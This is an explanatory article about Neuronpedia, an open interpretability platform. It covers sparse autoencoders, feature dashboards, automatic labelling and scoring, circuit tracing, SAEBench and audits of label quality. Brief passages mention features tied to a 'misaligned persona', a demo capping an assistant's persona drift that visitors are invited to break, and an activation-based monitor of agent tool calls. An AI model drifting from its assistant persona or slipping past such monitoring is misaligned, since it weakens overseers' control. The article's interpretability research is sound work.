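# The influence and reception of Neuronpedia in interpretability research

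## What Neuronpedia is and which laboratories publish through it

Neuronpedia is an open-source website for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had earlier founded a privacy startup, created it in 2023. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, it combines a public database of measurements from inside language models with free tools that let visitors experiment on those models without their own GPU. In November 2026 Neuronpedia listed 37 releases of research material, covering more than 40 models and over five terabytes of data. Most of those releases consist of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

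### From neurons to features

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The hidden units of these blocks are called neurons, and Neuronpedia is named after them. A neuron has one activation value for each token. The natural way to study a neuron is to collect the texts where its activation is highest and look for what they have in common.

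For many neurons, that question has no simple answer because they activate on several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats it as the basic obstacle to interpreting neurons, and proposes splitting a neuron's activations into separate clusters of meaning before explaining them. When a visitor to the 2023 version of the site asked how to explain a neuron with more than one meaning, Lin suggested joining the meanings with "or", as in "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin", but acknowledged that such explanations get unwieldy with four or five meanings.

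The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, researchers should look for directions in activation space, and an SAE is one way to find candidates.

An SAE is a second, much simpler network. Write h for the model's activation vector at one token in one layer. The SAE first computes

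z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then tries to rebuild the original vector from the result:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors, and training sets the values of all four. In the basic design f is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is much longer than h, and each of its entries is a feature. The entry's value is the feature's activation on that token, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the model's activation space. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

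‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second part, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, penalizes using many features at once. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) explains this sparsity penalty as a way to encourage features with one meaning each. The loss does not measure whether a feature has only one meaning, so a person or another model has to check.

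Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes SAEs trained on an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because so many people have studied it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and h has 768 entries. Bloom trained one SAE per layer on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each SAE has 24,576 features and took around three hours to train. The one for layer 9 accounts for 92% of the variance in the activations, with about 71 features (under 0.3%) active on an average token. When Bloom substituted the reconstruction for the real activations, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45, which suggests that the features capture most, but not all, of the information the later layers need.

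### One feature's page

Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own web page, called a feature dashboard. Lin and Bloom demonstrated the format in 2024 with feature 21474 of the layer-9 SAE, which Neuronpedia still hosts. Two automatic labels, which are short descriptions written by language models, appear at the top of the page. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "references to characters and elements from the Star Wars universe", and the later GPT-4o mini produced "references to the Jedi and their related characters or concepts".

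The page then lists the output tokens that the feature's direction makes more or less likely. "Skywalker" has the highest value, 1.17, followed by "Awakens", "Vader" and "Kenobi". The tokens it makes less likely, such as "Vog" and "iard", have no evident theme. The feature is active on 0.130% of tokens, or about one in 770.

The labels are based on each feature's top texts, the passages where its activation is highest. For Bloom's SAE, Neuronpedia searched 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* says that the site shows the top texts to an OpenAI model and asks what the feature is about. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* documents a later method that gives the labeling model 24 tokens around each activation peak, plus the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

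Top texts come from the extreme end of a feature's range, and Bloom warned that they "can be very misleading". Each dashboard therefore has a box where visitors can type new text and see the feature's activation on every token. Lin and Bloom typed a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activated on those names. This fits the label, but it would also fit a broader one such as "film characters". To rule that out, a visitor would have to type sentences about other films and find no activation. Neuronpedia carries both a narrow and a broad label for a second Star Wars feature in the same SAE, number 1778. The label generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo describes proper nouns from Star Wars, while the one generated by GPT-4o mini describes "references to popular films or film-related concepts".

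### From a game to an archive

Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, dates the site to the summer of 2023, when it was a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons rather than for features. Lin built it on data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and on Neuroscope, a collection of neuron data by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Lin then tried crowdsourcing the explanations by having visitors read a neuron's top texts and propose a description, which a language model scored. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin at first paid personally, so visitors could submit only three new explanations a day, and later ten.

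This grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. It collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. That comparison depends on the automatic scorer, which Lin acknowledged at the time often ignored a word's context. Lin ended the game in early 2024 because it addressed only one part of one research question.

Its replacement began with an unrequested upload. Soon after Bloom published the GPT-2 SAEs, Lin generated activation data for more than 3,000 features in each of the 12 layers, put the results on Neuronpedia, and told Bloom in a comment under the post ("I hope you don't mind"). Unsure how to cite the work, Lin named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and the abbreviation is still in those dashboards' web addresses. Lin later did the same for transcoders trained by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski. Transcoders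 are related to SAEs but approximate what an MLP layer computes. That upload added about 22,000 dashboards for one layer.

In March 2024 Lin and Bloom relaunched Neuronpedia as a platform for SAE research, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work. Lin did the engineering and design, and Bloom advised on direction. On March 31, 2025, Lin released the code and all public data. Anyone could now run a private copy with their own model or download the data, which took up more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and related objects, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activation records. The home page in late 2026 advertises a search over 50 million, fewer than the 60 million features and related objects the site already held in 2025, so that figure probably covers only a searchable part or is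 out of date.

### Who publishes there

A release on Neuronpedia usually corresponds to one research paper, as Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains, so the list of releases is a rough record of whose work is on the site. It is rough partly because of uploads like the one Lin made for Bloom. A laboratory's name on the list does not by itself show that the laboratory sought the listing.

Google DeepMind supplied the largest collections. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model, and for selected layers of a third. The researchers said that the cost of training a comprehensive set kept research outside industry from using SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 did the same for Gemma 3 and added transcoders. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and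 colleagues, 2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as a collaboration with Google DeepMind and counts more than 64 million features across ten models, about as many as all of Neuronpedia held ten months earlier.

Two Chinese groups cover other model families. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University contributed Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a companion set for a version of that model DeepSeek had trained to reason. Alibaba's Qwen Scope covers the company's Qwen models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced three of the Qwen Scope SAEs for Qwen 3.5 in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

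OpenAI is credited on Neuronpedia with an SAE for GPT-2 Small and a model of Python code in which most connections have zero weight. Researchers hope that the neurons of such a model will be readable without an SAE. Neuronpedia's existing labeling methods gave unhelpful descriptions of the model, such as "snippets of code", so the team wrote a new method that produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable". In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe the release as a collaboration with OpenAI and warn that the work "has not yet been fully validated".

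A shared host can keep an SAE available after its developer's own service closes. The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on chat data for Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than most academic groups work with, and offered access through its own demo and API. It then released the SAE publicly, as its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* records. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced dashboards, labels and steering for the SAE (steering changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations). Three months later, Goodfire retired its own service, according to a notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Neuronpedia still listed the SAE in November 2026.

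Among nonprofits, EleutherAI has an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on the site. Apollo Research has a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small from its work on end-to-end training, which selects features for their effect on the model's output as well as for accurate reconstruction. Stanford's NLP group has AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs perform poorly.

Independent researchers account for much of the rest. Adam Karvonen trained SAEs for four Qwen 3 models, and Andy Arditi trained a set for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and another for studying "misaligned persona" features. David Chanin appears on five releases, more than anyone else, but these are closer to in-house work than to outside publication because Chanin also develops SAELens, a software library for training SAEs that belongs to the same organization as Neuronpedia.

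A joint survey of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gives better evidence than the list does that competing laboratories choose the site. The group of 18 includes researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, as well as Lin. Goodfire's own page for the survey directs readers to the copy on Neuronpedia.

None of this establishes that what Neuronpedia hosts is sound. Within a day after Bloom published the GPT-2 SAEs, a reader pointed out a bug in the training code. Bloom investigated it, judged the results "still quite good", and left the SAEs up. When Lin uploaded Dunefsky and Chlenski's transcoders, the verification consisted of spot checks on the first few dashboards. Such checks can catch display errors but cannot establish whether a feature matches anything the model computes with.

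### Anthropic's tools and the move beyond SAEs

According to its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia first collaborated with Anthropic in June 2025, when it added circuit tracing, which diagrams how features in one prompt lead to the output. In 2026 it added four more tools from Anthropic and its Fellows program, which funds and mentors outside researchers. Unlike an SAE, none of the four describes an activation as a sum of entries from a fixed list.

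Lu and colleagues developed Assistant Axis in the Fellows program. It is a single direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant persona. The site's demo limits this drift in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and shows the resulting answers beside those of the unmodified model. Chanin and colleagues invite visitors to try to break it and acknowledge that this is possible.

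Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders compress an activation and rebuild it, but they compress it into ordinary text instead of z. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The descriptions are paragraphs instead of lists of features, but they can contain confabulations. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Lin and Chanin repeat that warning on the site and ask for benchmarks to measure the problem. They also tried the method on SAE features, and it sometimes produced reasonable labels, though they say they do not understand why.

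HeadVis displays attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Heads are harder to display than neurons because each one relates pairs of tokens across a whole passage. Like neurons, they can be polysemantic. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words, and also links each line break to the previous one.

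The Jacobian Lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compute how a small change in each layer's activation affects the model's final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. They then apply the model's own output step. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" tops the lens's list along the way. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

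Anthropic has a reason to publish through Neuronpedia, because its papers mostly study Claude, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, while Neuronpedia runs the same methods on open models. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic direct readers to Neuronpedia for open models, and Anthropic announced the interactive version of its natural language autoencoders as a collaboration with the site.

Other groups have also added non-SAE tools. MIT Media Lab contributed an experimental interface in October 2026. *ICA Lens*, by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues, followed in November and uses a classical statistical method to find directions without training an SAE. Neuronpedia brought back neurons that same month.

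Grants and donations fund most of Neuronpedia's work. Its home page lists its supporters as Decode Research (the organization behind the site and SAELens), Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (another AI safety fund), Manifund and Anthropic. Lin's acknowledgments of March 2025 did not include Anthropic, which suggests that its support began later. By November 2026, the home page tagged nine releases as "featured", five of them from Anthropic or its Fellows. Those five may well deserve the tag, but because Anthropic funds the site, their prominence there is weak evidence of how the wider field regards them.

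## How papers, circuit research and training programs use it

Researchers outside the labs that publish on Neuronpedia use the site to look up features, download data in bulk, compare SAEs and trace circuits in models they would otherwise have to run themselves. Papers from 2025 and 2026 document all these uses and differ most in how much they rely on the site's labels.

### Feature lookups and bulk data

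In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, used Neuronpedia to check labels they had produced themselves. They study AI agents, which are language models that can call external tools such as a market-data service. Their monitor converts a model's activations just before each step into SAE features and uses these to predict whether the step needs a tool. It is right 75.3% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. A simpler predictor using raw activations does better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE anyway because someone auditing a warning can look up the features behind it.

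That argument depends on the labels being informative. A language model wrote them from the texts that activated each feature most strongly, some of which came from Neuronpedia. Tatsat and Shater then compared some labels with Neuronpedia's descriptions, which they treated "only as a cross-check rather than as ground truth". The check is weak because both descriptions are language-model summaries of a feature's strongest activations and could omit the same thing. Some labels would be of little use to an auditor even if correct. For example, one of the five features that best predict a tool call in Gemma is labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation".

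Other papers rely much more heavily on the site's records. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) audits Neuronpedia's scores. It uses stored scoring runs, downloaded through the public API, for 500 random features of one GPT-2 Small SAE, the first 50 features in the same SAE, and 12 features from Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's files do not pin the version of the scoring code, so the researchers had to infer which version had produced the runs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations, using labels and activation examples from the site's bulk export.

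*Circuit Insights* (2025) uses Neuronpedia's labels as a baseline for a new method and says that the exact procedure behind them "is not documented in detail". Four months earlier, Lin (2025) had named the older procedure in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* and released the code for its successor. But the site holds labels from several methods, and in November 2025 Neuronpedia refreshed many of the Gemma Scope labels using another. A paper that compares itself with Neuronpedia's labels therefore has to give their method and date so that others can repeat the comparison.

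The API also runs models, which matters most for those too large for a university GPU. Neuronpedia announced Llama 3.3 70B as "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals", the weeks when authors answer reviewers at a major machine learning conference. Researchers can request a higher usage limit for free. In June 2025, Lin reported a record 100,000 API calls in a day, though a few scripts downloading features one at a time could account for most of them.

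### SAEBench

Hundreds of SAEs are available, and reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among them. An SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature, reconstructing everything perfectly but explaining nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Lin, one of its 15 authors, helped run the evaluations and built the results browser, which is on Neuronpedia.

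| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can detect a known concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature has arbitrary gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that ignores some words starting with S |
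| RAVEL | Whether editing features can move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms the detection of that class only |

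The main finding is that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual sparsity range. Larger SAEs reconstructed better and had more interpretable features, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts apart as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that methods without SAEs outperform them on several of the tasks.

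A year later, one of SAEBench's 15 authors audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). The paper calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard", though this is an insider's description, since Chanin works at Decode Research. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and the TPP score for deleting 50 features varied by 23% of its average. With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also used artificial activations with 16,384 known features from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built for such tests. On these activations, when the test deleted many features, SCR scores fell as true quality rose.

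Chanin concludes that researchers should not evaluate SAEs with SCR or TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led. The case for that design is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. Part of the evidence against relying on reconstruction is weaker too, because it rests on disagreement with these faulty metrics. The absorption result still stands, since Chanin did not audit it and the gaps between designs were large. The benchmark is little help in choosing among similar SAEs, because only seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined could reliably distinguish four variants of one design, and four of those seven measure reconstruction.

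### How circuit tracing works

An SAE lists the features present in a model's activations at one point. It does not explain how the model got from the prompt to the answer, because the features of one layer reach the next through an MLP, whose hidden units mix many features nonlinearly. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method that avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders.

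A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but h is the MLP's input, and the second equation predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing h. With a transcoder for every layer, a researcher can describe what each MLP computes on a prompt as a short list of active features. A per-layer transcoder predicts only its own MLP's output. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later MLPs, give simpler graphs but take more compute to train.

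An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the transcoder features active at each token, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever part of an MLP's output the transcoder failed to predict. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on a later one. To compute the edges, the method runs the prompt once and then freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers. Everything that connects two features is then linear, so the effect of feature s on a later feature t is exactly

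z_s (e_t · J d_s)

where z_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction s writes (its column of W_dec), e_t is the direction t reads (its row of W_enc), and J is the frozen map from one place in the model to the other.

The full graph is too dense to read, so software prunes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The researcher then groups features that seem to do the same job into "supernodes" and names them. The graph is still a hypothesis at this stage, so the researcher tests it with an intervention, setting some features to new values, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

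Anthropic released the tools on May 29, 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows program, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors, and the Neuronpedia version to Lin and Curt Tigges at Decode Research. A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets a graph within seconds, without writing code.

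The graphs also exposed a weakness in Neuronpedia's labels. Many features in later layers matter because of the next token they promote, but the older labeling method relied mostly on the token where the feature was active. It labeled one feature "citation numbers", although the next token in every example was the number 8. Lin's replacement method labels the same feature "say 8".

By June 13, about two weeks after the release, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. The total in August was just over 7,000, so the pace had dropped from more than 300 a day to around 40. Curiosity probably drove much of the early activity.

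### The Dallas example

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) demonstrates the method by prompting Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", which it could do by recalling a memorized link between the two cities, or by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. The graph contains a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests the second route. A graph for the same question about Oakland has California features in that position.

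They then reran the Dallas prompt with the two states' features swapped. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reports two related tests on the site. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" group made it answer "Texas". Each intervention removed one step and left the other working. Lin called this "pretty strong evidence" but not proof.

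Transcoder features are never negative in normal operation, so multiplying one by −4 does more than switch it off. It puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The swap shows that these features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model normally depends on them. The graph for Gemma also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the model appears to use both routes at once.

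### The Circuits Research Landscape

The fullest assessment of the method appeared on Neuronpedia itself. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which reports attempts to repeat and extend Anthropic's results on small open models. They found the graphs "generally sensible", though some parts were missing or uninterpretable.

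Some of the circuits were new. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has features that mark the end of a clause, and it uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The clause could end at "file", in which case a new subject should follow ("he was arrested"), or at "changed", in which case "the file" is the next subject ("was discarded"). Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

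Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found that the model combines several rough rules. Some features favor larger numbers regardless of the starting year, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

Four teams also split the work of comparing 11 kinds of transcoder. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Imitating the model more closely did not always raise the score, since extra training brought one set of transcoders closer to GPT-2's predictions but lowered its score from 0.723 to 0.705.

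Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that in many graphs, error nodes carry so much of the influence that nobody can trace the important circuit. They also acknowledge that each graph explains a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of the same sums contain features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. A transcoder may thus match an MLP's output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model organizes numbers, which is one reason to doubt that its features are the model's own parts.

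Because the method freezes attention, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one token and not another. OpenMOSS has since extended the method to cover attention. Lin and colleagues added OpenMOSS's version to Neuronpedia in April 2026 for Qwen3 1.7B, a smaller model than the one in the Dallas example.

### Labeling graphs automatically

Naming and grouping the features in an attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. They took five activating texts per feature from Neuronpedia, but instead of using the site's labels, they had GPT-5 mini write new descriptions and then sort them into supernodes.

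The pipeline produced a group for the missing step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the missing step and half with a country. However, GPT-5 mini was given the question and could infer the missing step from it, which might have biased it toward finding features for Texas, for example. This is less worrying because, in a second test, setting the group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it. These interventions were also much milder than the ones in the original Dallas demonstration, and they covered many prompts instead of one.

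The comparison with human annotators is less convincing. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups and 66.6% for human groups of similar size. But GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from those same descriptions, while people also consider the prompt and the rest of the graph. When the test used the texts that activate the features instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

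Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model pick ten for review, and found two interesting ones. In one, the prompt ends with a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicts "Fork". River features are active although the prompt never mentions water, which suggests the model is already preparing to name a river. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

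### Training programs

MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has close ties to Neuronpedia. Joseph Bloom was a MATS scholar under Neel Nanda around the time of the 2024 relaunch. According to MATS's *Can Rager*, Karvonen and Rager began SAEBench in the summer 2024 cohort, with Nanda and Decode Research as collaborators. MATS also lists the founding of Decode Research among that cohort's results but doesn't name the scholar who co-founded it. Much of this connection involves Nanda, who also supplied some of the site's first neuron data and co-wrote the *Landscape* post. Lin's newsletter has advertised places in Nanda's MATS stream.

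Neuronpedia's links to ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, are looser. Rager took the course before MATS. Zach Goldfine, who was studying its curriculum in 2026, built a tool that lets AI coding agents repeat the experiments in interpretability papers on other models, and Neuronpedia plans to list the results. Neither case shows that ARENA's own exercises use the site.

Some of the teaching is open to anyone. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire recorded a two-part video introduction, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, to accompany the *Landscape* post. Tech Jobs for Good's *Reviewing* (2025) advertised a free evening in Atlanta where Stepan Shabalin, a main contributor to the post, would go through it with aspiring researchers.

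### Praise and citations

The warmest praise from named people comes from collaborators. Hanna and colleagues, who built the integration of their library into Neuronpedia with Lin, thank Lin for "invaluable help and support". Three of the four authors list Anthropic, which now funds the site, as their affiliation, and Hanna has since co-written Neuronpedia's newsletter. In the technology press, an episode of the *Latent Space* podcast on the uses of interpretability included a demonstration of the circuit tracer, though this was more coverage than endorsement.

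Citation counts would be more independent, but they measure a website's use poorly. Papers that cite Neuronpedia usually list it as software by Lin from 2023, but many uses of the site leave no such entry. Tatsat and Shater describe checking labels on the site, yet their reference list omits it. SAEBench links to its results browser in the abstract, but a citation index does not count web links. An index also gives a brief mention the same weight as a citation in a paper built on thousands of downloaded labels. Liu and Deng (2026), for instance, cite the site in the related-work section of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* as an example of online tools for inspecting features.

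## Tests of Neuronpedia's automatic labels and scores

Neuronpedia holds far more labels than people could check. Sometimes a label is bad because the labeling model missed a pattern in the feature's top texts, and a better method can fix it. The problem can also be the feature itself. If its top texts have no common pattern, no description of them will be accurate. Three audits from 2026 that used Neuronpedia's own data found examples of both problems, and one also found a flaw in the scores meant to reveal bad labels.

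### How Neuronpedia makes and scores a label

Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* documents its original labeling method, which Lin adapted from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. The labeling model receives the top-activating texts as lists of tokens, each paired with its activation. To score a label, OpenAI had a second model read it and predict the activation on every token in a set of texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

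Predicting every token is expensive. EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, and its own pipeline $1,300 with an open model. Neuronpedia adopted fuzzing, one of the cheaper scores in that pipeline. Another language model, the judge, receives the label and short passages with some tokens marked. The marks show where the feature was active in some passages and are on arbitrary tokens in the others, where it was inactive. The judge classifies each passage by whether the marked tokens fit the label.

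Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula for the score, which statisticians call balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of passages where the feature was active, and TP is how many of those the judge accepted. N is the number where it was inactive, and TN is how many of those the judge rejected. Balanced accuracy averages the two rates, TP/P and TN/N, which matters when a test has more passages of one kind. A typical GPT-2 run on the site has 20 active passages and five inactive ones, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

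### Features with no clear pattern

An appendix to *SAEVerbalizer* reports the worst result for the site. Before training a model on Neuronpedia's labels, the researchers inspected 200 random features by hand from one Gemma Scope 2 SAE, which has about 262,000 features and covers layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the 200, the top-activating texts were too varied to show a coherent pattern. Of the labels for the other 45, 23 were accurate (11.5% of the sample) and 22 were not.

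The 22 are labeling failures, because people could see a pattern and the label was wrong. That group has only 45 labels, so the true share of accurate ones could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%. The 155 count mainly against the SAE, though some may have a pattern that the inspection missed. If a feature promotes a particular next token, its top texts can look unrelated until someone compares the tokens after each peak, and the appendix does not mention such a comparison.

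The sample covers one layer of one very wide SAE, and other layers may well be better. To select training data, the researchers had a Qwen model check that a feature's top texts shared a pattern, that the label was specific, and that at least seven in eight texts fit it. The dataset sizes imply that at most about 26,000 of the 262,000 features at layer 31 passed, which is close to the manual result. At layer 16, at least 50,000 passed.

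Features with low index numbers were also more likely to pass. Gemma Scope 2 uses the Matryoshka design, which gives priority to these features during training. A random sample of a wide SAE contains few of them, so a researcher who mostly works with low-numbered features will probably find better labels, on average, than those in the sample.

The researchers still trained on the site's labels, using up to 48,000 filtered ones per SAE. They checked 50 of these by hand and found that they generally fit. Some of the faulty labels they found elsewhere were too broad. For example, one feature is labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its activation consistently peaks on the word "forever".

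### The same sentence in two alphabets

A label can fit the texts that activate a feature most and still mislead people about other texts. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features stay active when the same content appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so both versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning. If a feature is active on only one version, the cause must be the script or the way the model splits it into tokens.

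Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian and used Claude Opus 4.6 to paraphrase each in all three languages. Native speakers corrected the faulty paraphrases. Karne then ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token.

A feature qualified for a sentence if its Neuronpedia label described content rather than form and it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Those two texts differ in language, script and wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to meaning. The miss rate is the share of qualifying feature-sentence pairs in which the feature was inactive on another version of the sentence.

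| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features were not active on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions, averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. For example, a feature labeled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries, but not on the Cyrillic-script Serbian version.

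Karne warns that the gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound. Karne selected only features that were active on the English original, which makes them likely to be active on an English rewording too, an advantage Serbian did not have. The comparison between Serbian's two scripts avoids this bias because Karne used neither to select features. The Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin one at layer 53 and about the same at layer 16.

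Cyrillic text takes about 15% more tokens than Latin text, but this explains little of the difference in which features the two scripts activate. Karne favors training data as the explanation, since Serbian accounts for under 0.3% of web pages and people write it online mostly in Latin letters. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A miss also does not prove that the model failed to represent the concept, because the feature may have been active earlier in the sentence or a more general feature may have activated instead.

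The study tests the features more than the labeling. When Karne dropped the requirement that the label describe content, the miss rates barely changed. They were also similar whether Claude Sonnet or the site's default model, Gemini Flash Lite, wrote the labels, so a stronger labeling model would not help. In a manual check of features with misses, the labels mostly fit the texts that activated those features most strongly.

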